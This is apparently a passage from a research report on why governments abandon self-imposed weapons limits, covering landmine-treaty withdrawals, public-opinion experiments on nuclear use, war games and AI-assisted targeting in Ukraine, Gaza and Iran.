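| Lithuania | Overwhelming majority | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157 to 18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413 to 15, with 3 abstentions | 20 February 2026 |

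The Latvian count comes from Perepechko's *The Latvian Parliament supported the countryʼs withdrawal from the Convention*, the Finnish one from Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift* and the Polish one from the Ukrainian news site prm.ua. The Finnish committee describes the votes in the Baltic parliaments as overwhelming. Opinion in Poland had moved quickly. In February 2024, PISM's *Defence of Baltic States, Poland Runs into Ottawa Treaty on Mines* still called leaving the treaty a last resort for Poland, though perhaps a necessary step for the Baltic states, which have little territory to retreat into.

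### The argument over mines

The governments' best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), published by the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes the fortified line of more than 800 kilometres that Russia built in southern Ukraine. Its dense minefields slowed Ukraine's 2023 offensive and exposed the attackers to artillery. But the paper's account covers all kinds of mines, including anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty has never banned, so it is hard to tell how much the anti-personnel mines contributed.

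The treaty's supporters dispute the military value of landmines as well as the morality of using them. The director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines argued before Latvia's parliament that Russia has modern equipment for crossing minefields and commanders who accept heavy losses (ICBL, 2025). Minefields slow such an army only if troops watch them and fire on anyone crossing. The director also said that about 85 per cent of the victims of these mines are civilians and 40 per cent are children. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020.

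Withdrawing states reply that they would lay mines only in wartime, map them and clear them afterwards. UNICEF Finland objected that countries using the same methods still have mines in the ground and many civilian victims. Finland's army is well organised and kept minefield records before 2012, so its plan is probably more credible than most, but nobody can map a minefield reliably while retreating under fire.

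The ICBL's director also asked what use rules for war would be if states kept them only in peacetime. The Finnish Red Cross similarly objected that each withdrawal makes it more normal to drop humanitarian rules when danger grows. By contrast, Latvia's foreign affairs committee chair, Ināra Mūrniece, said that leaving the treaty would let the armed forces use "all means possible" to defend citizens, according to the Saeima (2025). Both sides agree that the treaty would restrict these countries most in a war with Russia, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to leave.

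By December 2026 the Ottawa Treaty had 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines. Finland plans to make a million, about as many as it gave up (Newdick, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, 2026). Overton, in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026), warns that the plan could reverse decades of humanitarian progress.

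### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine joined the landmine treaty in 2005 and decided to stop obeying it while at war. A member can normally leave with six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, Article 20(3) keeps it bound until the conflict is over. Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw during the war, so in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending its participation instead. Its parliament supported the decision with 299 votes (Bereziuk, *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*).

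*Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (Petrenko, 2025) gives the government's argument that the treaty unfairly limited the defence of the country under attack, because Ukraine had kept its obligations while Russia was never bound and used mines widely. The argument relies on reciprocity, but the treaty does not make any country's obligations depend on its enemy's conduct.

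In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), the lawyer Robert Kolb examined whether any rule allows the suspension. The treaty has no clause on suspension. One could argue that a state allowed to leave the treaty may also take the smaller step of suspending it, but the suspension would then have to meet the conditions for leaving, so it could not begin until the war ends. The general law of treaties allows suspension if another member commits a serious breach, but Russia is not a member. It also allows suspension if compliance becomes impossible, but Ukraine can physically avoid laying mines.

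Kolb leaves open one argument for suspending the treaty, that circumstances have fundamentally changed. A state may suspend a treaty on this ground if it did not foresee the change, peace was an essential basis of its consent, and the change has transformed its obligations. Ukraine's foreign ministry says the country could not have foreseen Russia's invasion. Kolb considers this arguable but very uncertain, because no international court has accepted such a plea since the modern rules came into force. Delval and Rogers are more doubtful because the treaty exists to restrain the use of mines in war. Their objection seems decisive for the ban on use, but a little weaker for the bans on making and keeping mines, which also apply in peacetime. Even if its claim were valid, Ukraine would have to consult the other members first.

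Norway, Switzerland and at least four other members formally objected, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. This did not change Ukraine's conduct. In *Ukraine*, Mine Action Review, a group that monitors mine clearance, accuses the country of the most serious violations in the treaty's history for using, producing and stockpiling mines, but adds that Russia uses far more. By August 2026 Ukraine had not given notice of withdrawal.

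According to Delval and Rogers, Russia's neighbours saw that Ukraine could not leave the treaty during a war, so they left while they lawfully could. A clause meant to hold states to the treaty in wartime therefore gave them a reason to leave before a war began. Any binding protocol on autonomous weapons under the CCW would have a similar clause. Kolb fears that such clauses may also discourage states from joining.

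### Value, visibility and who pressed for the exit

| Limit | How useful the weapon seemed | Whether rivals could see a breach | Who pressed to end or break the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, Japan | Very useful to the naval staff, unaffordable to the cabinet of 1930 | Mostly, though not the exact size of ships | Naval officers, with help from opposition politicians |
| Test pause, United States | Useful to the laboratories and chiefs, less so to scientific advisers | Yes in the atmosphere, poorly underground | Laboratories and chiefs, whom two presidents resisted |
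| Test pause, Soviet Union | Useful enough to break a promise | Yes, once the bombs exploded | Khrushchev |
| Biological weapons, United States | Of little use, except to the chiefs | Hardly | The chiefs opposed the limit from the start, and Nixon overruled them |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Very promising | Hardly | Party leaders, scientists and the military, in secret |
| Landmines, Finland | Useful | Yes in use, less easily in storage | Government and armed forces together |
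| Landmines, Latvia and Estonia | Of little use, on the commanders' public advice | As for Finland | Defence ministers, ahead of their commanders |
| Landmines, Ukraine | Useful against an enemy already using them | Partly | President and parliament, during the war |
| Cluster munitions, Lithuania | Useful as an option, though it had none | Yes in use, less easily in storage | Defence ministers |

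Military value, the first of Lamberth and Scharre's conditions, explains a good deal here. It depends as much on what a government fears, and whether it already has a substitute, as on what the weapon can do. American and Soviet leaders reached opposite conclusions about the same germs within a few years of each other, and Latvia's minister reached opposite conclusions about the same mines. A country with many skilled pilots might give up autonomous drones with little loss, while one that is running out of soldiers might think them essential.

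The risk of detection seems to have affected how governments ended a limit more than whether they ended it. Japan gave notice before building battleships that others would eventually see, and Khrushchev announced nuclear tests that others could not miss. The Soviet leaders stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention because they could break it in secret. Similarly, outsiders would probably notice if a government dropped a limit on the huge data centres that train AI models, but they might never learn that it had broken a rule about the software inside a weapon.

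These cases give little reason to assume that officers will be the ones pressing to build a forbidden weapon. Civilians restrained eager officers in Japan in 1930 and in both United States cases, but the other cases fit this pattern poorly. Politicians led the departures in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, and Khrushchev overrode a scientist who advised restraint. The cases are not a random sample, and weak evidence about private military advice may distort some of them.

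A limit on development has one advantage over a ban on use, because a government that abandons it still needs time to build the weapons. Japan's battleship *Yamato* did not enter service until December 1941, five years after the naval limits ended, and Finland has to build a new production line before it can replace the mines it destroyed. An AI limit that allowed research and banned only deployment would cause a much shorter delay, because a state could copy finished software onto its existing drones within days. To get a delay like Japan's, negotiators would have to limit something slow to build, such as chip factories or data centres, but most of those also serve civilian users, who would object.

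## Surveys, experiments and war games

In an experiment, researchers can change one fact at a time, while historians can't rerun 1941 with a different president or enemy. The researchers divide people at random into groups, give each group a slightly different story about a war, and compare their answers. Because chance decides who reads which story, a large difference between the groups probably comes from the change in the story.

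Most of these experiments involve ordinary voters, and most of the early ones concern nuclear weapons. Voters' views matter because a civilian leader who expects voters to punish a broken promise has a selfish reason to keep a red line, even after losing all other motivation to keep it.

### What voters would tolerate

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino began this line of research with *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Several hundred Americans read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and that the president could destroy the laboratory with either nuclear or conventional weapons. Both attacks would kill the same number of civilians. When each had a 90 per cent chance of success, fewer than one in five people preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack had only a 45 per cent chance, about half did. Many people who would otherwise have avoided nuclear weapons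 were willing to use them for a clear military advantage.

Sagan and Valentino then designed a harder choice, modelled on Truman's in 1945. A representative sample of Americans took the survey in July 2015, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Respondents read an invented news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could either send troops on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 of them, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war.

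*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to a ground campaign. In a separate group that read about a conventional strike with the same death toll, 67 per cent preferred the strike. The 11-point difference is a rough measure of how much people objected to nuclear weapons in particular. Many respondents evidently had little objection to killing civilians on this scale if it saved American soldiers.

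Another group was told that the nuclear strike would kill two million people. Almost half still preferred it to the ground campaign, and 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it, according to Washington Monthly. In experiments summarised by the War Prevention Initiative, Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells also found that people were more likely to support a nuclear attack if the president had decided on it than if the choice was theirs. A leader who breaks a limit needs voters only to tolerate the decision, and these results suggest that more voters would do so than would choose it themselves.

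Some respondents had motives besides saving soldiers. One version of the survey offered a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that 41.1 per cent accepted the deal, but 40.3 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike. Some wanted revenge on Iranians in general. *To ‘use or not to use’ nuclear weapons?* (Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues, 2025) studied the reasons people gave in a similar scenario and found that many of those who thought of the bomb as retribution chose the attack that would kill two million.

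Studies in other countries have found similar attitudes. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that support for an attack fell as expected civilian deaths rose. A Lawfare article that also covers China concludes that a majority or near-majority in each of the five countries would support nuclear use if it had military advantages.

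### How the wording changes the answer

In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Carpenter and Montgomery repeated the question about conventional bombing with 2,500 Americans and varied how they asked it. The main figures are in their *Americans to Trump* (OpenGlobalRights).

| Version of the question | Share choosing to attack the city |
|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino, conventional strike | 67% |
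| Sagan and Valentino, nuclear strike | 56% |
| Sagan and Valentino, nuclear strike, with a peace deal also on offer | 40% |
| Carpenter and Montgomery, conventional strike, original wording | 57% |
| Carpenter and Montgomery, after a question about whether attacking civilians is wrong | 46% |
| Carpenter and Montgomery, people answer in their own words | 34% |

Nearly half of those who answered in their own words rejected both options and wanted to withdraw, negotiate or bomb only military targets. Carpenter and Montgomery conclude that the original survey had pushed people into supporting a war crime by offering only two choices. They also found that 45 per cent of people who knew such attacks were illegal chose one, compared with 72 per cent of those who didn't. But people who know the law may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the drop to 46 per cent, which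 came from varying the questions at random.

A president can reject both options and ask for a third, so the open question is the better guide to what people would do in the president's place. Voters who learn of an attack afterwards can only approve or disapprove, so Sagan and Valentino's question about approval is more useful for predicting whether they would punish the leader.

Carpenter and Montgomery also expect a real crisis to restrain the public more than a survey does, because lawyers, campaigners and politicians would talk about the law. Sagan and Valentino tested something close to this in a 2025 experiment described in CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. They gave people arguments for and against nuclear use together, as a public debate would. Most arguments had little effect once people had heard the other side. The warning that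 American use would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons later still reduced support, and it had much more effect than legal and moral arguments.

The same warning would be less persuasive about autonomous weapons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so using one would set an obvious precedent. A leader whose enemy already has drones that choose their own targets can say that the precedent has been set.

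*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) surveyed 2,957 Americans in 2024, using the Iran scenario but varying the expected American deaths from 100 to 40,000. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of them as expected American deaths rose. Some who rejected a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians supported it when they saw it beside one that would kill two million. Support was also higher for a strike that cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero than for one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both would save 8,000 lives.

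If leaders think the same way, the officials who draw up their options have a good deal of influence. A proposal to let drones choose targets in one sector might look moderate beside one to let them do so everywhere. A promise that machines will replace every soldier in a dangerous position may also persuade leaders more than its effect on total casualties justifies.

Some critics doubt that answers to invented stories predict anything. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the stories leave out real political stakes, so their experiment, run before the 2016 election, used Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons. Party loyalty would matter in a real case, because a leader who broke a limit would already have millions of committed supporters. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen argue in *Breaking Bad?* that such surveys may also make people less sensitive to the law of war.

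### Reciprocity and broken promises

Chilton tested whether public opinion pressures governments to obey the law of war. His experiment gave qualified support to the idea that democracies may comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. The result agrees with Morrow's data from past wars, but it suggests that public pressure would weaken once the enemy had broken the rule.

Breaking a public commitment can damage a leader politically, an effect political scientists call an audience cost. In experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out of the crisis from the start. By analogy, a leader who had publicly ruled out a weapon might lose support for using it, even among voters who had no objection to the weapon itself.

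But Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president could avoid much of this cost by saying that new information had justified the change. Leaders get new information every day in wartime. One could say that the enemy had fielded autonomous weapons first, and the evidence might be secret. These experiments were about threats against other countries, so it is only a plausible guess that the findings apply to self-imposed limits.

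### What people think of autonomous weapons

Early polls found that most Americans who had an opinion opposed autonomous weapons, but pollsters hadn't described any situation in which a country might want them. Horowitz added such situations in two experiments in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). People were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons to protect American troops.

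Horowitz's results suggest that public support for limits on developing autonomous weapons would fall as rivals built them, and that support for limits on using them would fall as casualties rose. Rivals are likely to build such weapons in a long war, and casualties are likely to rise. He ran the experiments when autonomous weapons still seemed remote to most people, so the effects may be larger or smaller now.

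In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka examined why people object to autonomous weapons. They tested three concerns with a large sample of Americans: that the weapons make mistakes, that nobody is responsible when they do, and that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity. Attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people thought the weapons were compared with weapons under human control. They found only limited evidence that concern about dignity increased opposition.

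This makes opposition fragile, because an objection about errors disappears if the weapon improves, or if people believe it has. Voters can't test a drone, so they have to rely on the defence ministry and the manufacturer, who both have reasons to report good results. In wartime, much of the contrary evidence would be secret. An objection based on dignity would still apply however accurate the weapon became, but fewer people seem to hold it strongly.

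For *Beyond Killer Robots*, which offers the broadest evidence, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention.

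People in every country liked the automatic system least, but its average rating fell below the neutral score of 4 only in Britain (3.89). Ratings were higher for software that identifies targets for air strikes or suggests attacks during combat. Public opinion therefore gives leaders a little more reason to be careful with autonomous weapons than with decision-support systems such as Maven, a distinction that most of the official limits also make.

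Jungherr and colleagues then looked at which attitudes went with support for all six uses. The belief that AI benefits society had the strongest link to support. Other things being equal, people who scored one point higher on that belief gave ratings about 0.45 points higher on average, and people who were one point more hawkish gave ratings 0.17 points higher. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with the overall score, although people who held it more strongly were less supportive of the automatic system.

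People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that some people who regard AI as dangerous conclude that their own country needs it. That would fit Horowitz's finding about rivals, but a one-time survey can't show which belief causes the other. Frightening people about AI may not be a good way to win support for limits on it.

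Respondents were asked about a defensive automatic system, so the survey probably found more support for autonomous weapons than it would have if the question had been about an attack. But they were considering a weapon in general, without being told that soldiers were dying or that an enemy was using the same technology. Horowitz's experiments suggest that either detail would have raised support. The sample also leaves out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose people have the most recent experience of wars in which such weapons matter.

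### Politicians and officers

Public opinion can restrain leaders only if they pay attention to it. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo described a hypothetical crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and varied whether the public supported using force. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public supported it, and they expected ignoring public opinion to hurt them politically.

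Researchers have since tested the same idea in experiments about nuclear weapons. The participants were British members of parliament, American government employees and British government employees. They imagined they were advising the president or prime minister after Iran had killed at least 4,700 of their country's troops with chemical weapons. Half read that 81 per cent of the public would support a nuclear response, and the other half read that 81 per cent would oppose it. All three groups were significantly more willing to recommend a nuclear strike when they had read that the public would support it.

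When North Korea had already used nuclear weapons in the scenario, the poll affected the British government employees but had no clear effect on the others. Public opinion may matter most before either side has broken a limit. Once the enemy has broken it, officials probably give more weight to military plans and to deterring another attack. If the same is true of AI, voters would have the most influence over whether their government is the first to drop a limit, and much less over how it responds to an enemy that has already dropped it.

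These officials were responding to a poll that showed a huge majority on one side. Real leaders would have several polls, taken before anyone knew what the war would be like. They can also change public opinion by speaking, or keep the decision secret so that the public never forms an opinion on it.

Press, Sagan and Valentino thought elites might not differ dramatically from the public in their views on nuclear weapons. Later studies found significant gaps, and several found officials strongly averse to nuclear use even when it offered a large military advantage. Surveys of the public may therefore exaggerate how readily leaders would break the limit on nuclear use.

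Military officers are harder to survey, and the few studies of their views on AI mostly measure trust in the technology. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed senior officers at two American war colleges for an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2023). They tended to distrust AI-enhanced weapons but still supported adopting them. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed nearly a thousand Australian officer cadets and found that most were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal robots.

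In Legro's terms, this is evidence that the culture of these armed forces does not yet favour giving machines full autonomy. That may change, because the American officers supported adoption despite their doubts, and today's cadets will command forces that have trained with these systems for years. Neither study shows what an officer would do if ordered to switch on an autonomous mode, or after losing half a unit while fighting without it.

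### Officials at play

In a war game, players act as governments or commanders and respond as a crisis develops, while umpires decide the results of their moves. The Pentagon ran many such games in the Cold War, and the players often came from the offices that would have handled a real crisis. They argued for hours or days, while a survey respondent may spend a few minutes alone.

For *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied the declassified records of 26 of these games, played between 1958 and 1972. He found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, including against opponents who had none to retaliate with. Their reluctance contrasts sharply with the public's answers about Iran.

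Pauly asked which of five reasons best explains why states have not used nuclear weapons: fear of retaliation, doubts about their military usefulness, the danger of setting a precedent, damage to reputation, or ethics. Records of the players' discussions are good evidence because the players had to persuade each other. But people trying to persuade a general may choose practical arguments over moral ones, as the British planners may have done in their 1944 report on gas, so the records may not fully explain why players held back.

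Players also knew that nobody would die and that their colleagues were watching. Low stakes could make people reckless, or could make restraint easier, because a player can accept defeat without losing a real country. It is unclear which effect is larger.

Paul Bracken, who helped prepare the Pentagon's 1983 war game Proud Prophet, recounts that Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, secretly played in it himself. The players followed the government's real plans, and the game ended in a general nuclear war. In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes two games that Barack Obama's officials played, in which Russia invaded the Baltic states and used one nuclear weapon against NATO forces. The deputies to the cabinet secretaries chose a conventional response, but the secretaries, in their own game, chose to fire nuclear weapons at Belarus.

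In Obama's case, both groups were mostly civilians from the same administration with much the same information. Pauly's larger sample is better evidence of how American officials usually behaved in the 1960s, but the later games show how much can depend on who takes part.

Playing a war game does not commit anyone to act the same way afterwards. In September 1964, senior American officials, including McGeorge Bundy and General Curtis LeMay, played a war game about Vietnam called SIGMA II. In the game, American bombing failed to make North Vietnam give up, and the United States was drawn deeper into the war. The government began its sustained bombing campaign the following March.

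### Games about delegation

A few games let players decide how much to delegate to machines. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describe a game set in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous weapons. Players changed how much autonomy their machines had during the conflict, partly to show the other side that they were serious. At one point the machines' speed led to escalation the players had not intended.

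Leaders usually justify more autonomy by saying it is useful in battle. In this game, taking humans out of the decision also sent a message to the enemy, somewhat like mobilising an army. A leader who had promised to keep humans in control might therefore drop that limit early in a crisis, before any fighting had shown that autonomy was necessary. But one game can only show that this is possible, and its players were not ministers who would have to answer for the result.

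*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports a much larger series of war games with 580 players. The games varied whether each side could attack the other's nuclear communications through computer networks. Players who feared for their own communications did not rush to fire first, but the vulnerability encouraged them to give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had done the same because an attack might cut him off from his commanders. Jamming could similarly tempt leaders to give drones advance authority to attack.

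Researchers have also had language models play the leaders, which is far cheaper than assembling experts. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions and in strategy. Games with models may help test software that advises commanders, but they are poor evidence of whether a human leader would keep a promise.

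### Invented wars and real ones

The surveys fit the historical record well, since American voters did not punish the administration for dropping the limit on submarine warfare in 1941. Respondents who tolerated killing Iranian civilians to save soldiers also behaved as Downes would expect voters to behave in a costly war.

These findings fit the nuclear record less well. If so many voters would tolerate a nuclear attack that saved troops, it is puzzling that presidents refused to order one in Korea and Vietnam. The greater reluctance of officials in Pauly's games could explain part of this. Presidents may also have overestimated the public backlash. Nixon feared an uproar. Even if most voters had approved, a large and angry minority could have protested, and allied governments could have closed their bases to American forces.

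Opinion can also change long after a war. Stanford News reports that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings in August 1945, but 46 per cent thought them right in 2015. Truman faced the voters in 1948, while the bombings were still popular. Later disapproval can make future leaders more likely to respect a limit, but it comes too late to deter the leader who breaks it.

Sagan and Valentino argue that their survey, if anything, understated the public's willingness to kill civilians, because an invented story cannot reproduce the anger and urgency of a real war. Carpenter and Montgomery expect the opposite. The American war with Iran in 2026 allows a partial comparison. *How Americans View the Iran War*, by the Institute for Global Affairs, reports that Americans disapproved of the administration's handling of the war, were troubled by moves that would increase Iranian civilian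 casualties, and were reluctant to risk ground troops.

That seems to favour Carpenter and Montgomery, but in the hypothetical war Iran attacked first, whereas in the real one Americans blamed Washington as much as Tehran. Americans also divided by party, with 73 per cent of Republicans approving of Trump's handling of the war. Voters may be much more willing to let a leader drop a limit after a surprise attack than in a war they think their own government could have avoided.

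## AI in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

People who answer surveys or play war games know that nobody will die. In Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, armed forces have used AI with lives at stake, so these wars come closer to the conditions in which leaders would have to keep a red line. But most of the evidence from them comes from officials, soldiers and companies with an interest in keeping secrets, avoiding blame or selling products.

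News reports often conflate three different events. Soldiers may break a rule that still applies to them. Their superiors may relax a rule, so that soldiers who do what it used to forbid are following orders, though those orders may still violate the law of war. Or a person may still approve each strike, as the rule formally requires, while the time for approval shrinks to seconds, which can happen without anyone deciding that it should.

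### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

Ukraine had no public rule like Directive 3000.09 when Russia invaded in 2022. Its limit is mainly officials' statements that a person decides on each strike, and ministers have never treated that limit as permanent. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital minister and from January 2026 defence minister, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

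Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine from kilometres away, using video from a camera on the drone. Jammers drown out the radio link, often in the last few hundred metres, and the signal also fades as the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Reuters reported in 2024 that most Ukrainian units hit their targets with only 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, and that new pilots might manage 10 per cent. An official at Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, expected about 80 per cent with AI guidance. If that forecast was right, a unit with a 40 per cent hit rate would need 1.25 drones for each hit instead of 2.5, so guidance software would help it as much as doubling its supply of drones.

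This software usually provides terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the drone follows it by its appearance even if the signal is lost. Because a person has chosen the specific target, the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. But the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian comes into view after the link fails, and the software may lose the target and lock onto something else.

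Drones that search an area and pick their own targets would be much more autonomous. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported a claim by the Ukrainian company Saker that its Scout drone had already carried out some attacks without human oversight. If true, this would contradict officials' statements about human approval, but it would not break any published Ukrainian rule. Saker was selling the drone, so it had a reason to exaggerate.

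Public evidence for terminal guidance is much better. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that Ukraine ordered about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones its factories made that year. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the company Auterion to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. Ukraine has also tested automatic gun turrets against Russian attack drones. The turrets raise fewer objections because they fire at machines.

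In March 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quoted Matviyuk, a developer at the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian firms interviewed said they always left the final decision to a person because the risk of hitting civilians was too high. Companies have a reason to tell journalists this, but Matviyuk also admitted a weakness in the technology, which makes the account more believable. His admission also suggests that the restraint depends on the software being poor, and that firms will have less reason to keep a person in control once it can find camouflaged targets.

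Since 2024 the Russian and Ukrainian armies have also countered jamming without autonomy, by flying large numbers of drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which jammers cannot block. The pilot keeps full control until impact. The fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag, so both armies use it alongside guidance software. They adopted fibre because it worked, and there is no sign that either did so to protect a limit on autonomy.

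No Ukrainian official appears to have signed an order lifting a limit on military AI. Civilian ministers set up Brave1 to fund developers. They also award military units points for filmed hits, and the units can spend these points on new drones. Units can therefore acquire more autonomous drones through thousands of purchases, much as American civilians lost custody of nuclear weapons through many small decisions. Ministers know about the general trend and encourage it, but may not know what software a particular brigade is using.

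President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the world needed rules for AI in weapons, and warned that drones would soon attack people with no human involved. This shows that a leader at war can still want an international limit. But Zelensky wanted the rules to bind Russia too, and did not offer to stop Ukraine's own work before Russia agreed.

Russia had declared no limit on autonomy beyond the general law of war, so its forces had no specific promise to break. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said it had examined a Russian drone, the V2U, which could find and select targets using a small commercial AI computer. Ukrainian officers reported similar computers in some of Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones. Captured hardware is good evidence of what a drone could do, but not of whether Russian crews let it choose targets or who in Moscow approved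 that. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising such finds, because they make its own programme look like a response in kind.

### The Israeli thresholds after 7 October 2023

Before its war in Gaza, Israel had announced no special limit on decision-support systems, but its military had internal rules on how many civilians a strike could put at risk. The *New York Times* described these rules in December 2024, after interviewing more than a hundred soldiers and officials. Officers had usually attacked only when they expected to harm no civilians. They could sometimes risk about five, and rarely ten or more.

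Hamas began its attack at about 6:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023. At 1 p.m., according to the same investigation, the Israeli high command gave mid-ranking officers authority to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. It briefly capped the total at 500 civilians a day, then dropped the cap. Senior commanders also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they expected to endanger more than 100 people.

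These officers were following a rule that their superiors had relaxed, so their strikes are not evidence of disobedience. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but said they still complied with the law. The law of war sets no numerical limit on civilian harm. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and an officer has to judge this case by case. A standing allowance of 20 civilians for any low-ranking fighter is hard to reconcile with that test, although Israel says it assesses every target individually.

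Published accounts attribute the order to the generals but do not establish whether the cabinet approved the number beforehand or learned of it later. Ministers gave little sign of wanting the old thresholds. Three days after the attack, the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, told troops that he had "released all the restraints". The order resembles Admiral Stark's 1941 submarine order, which officers also issued within hours of a surprise attack and civilians left in place. Both orders fit Morrow's finding that limits are most at risk at the start of a war.

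Israel's military tightened some of its rules from November 2023 and roughly halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger to kill a low-ranking fighter who posed no immediate threat. By then foreign governments were criticising the bombing, which would fit Prorok and Appel's argument about democratic partners. Israel was also saving ammunition, so the change is weak evidence that outside pressure worked. The tightened rules were still much looser than those before the war.

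### Lavender

Looser thresholds mattered more because the military had many targets. Yuval Abraham reported in April 2024, for the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call*, that a system called Lavender had supplied tens of thousands of them. Six anonymous intelligence officers told him that the software compared data on Gaza's residents with data on known militants and scored each person from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Officers chose the minimum score for a target, so they could add people to the list by lowering it.

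At its peak, these officers said, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, the military checked a sample by hand, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and allowed its wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people had been marked wrongly. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was male, and called himself a "stamp of approval". Just Security cites the reports on Lavender as an example of operators treating a machine's recommendation as though a human had made the decision.

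The Israeli military disputes much of this. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The two accounts disagree less about the software than about how people used it. A database that combines sources can also produce a ranked list, and officers can spend only 20 seconds on an independent examination that the rules require. Abraham's sources agreed on the main points and admitted to conduct that reflected badly on them. But there were only six of them, nobody outside the military can check the error rate, and some may have wanted to shift blame to a machine or to their commanders.

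If the officers' account is right, the military still required human approval but reduced it to little more than a formality. This failure is separate from the relaxed threshold for civilian deaths. A careful reviewer who was allowed to risk 20 civilians could still approve a strike that killed a whole family without breaking Israeli orders. Lowering the limit to zero would not stop a hasty reviewer from approving a strike on the wrong person.

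### American targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. Directive 3000.09 barely covers decision-support systems such as Maven, so the clearest public promise about AI came after the war had begun. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in a video that AI tools were sifting vast amounts of data. He added that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as Newswav reports. The promise includes no minimum time for a person's review and no required checks.

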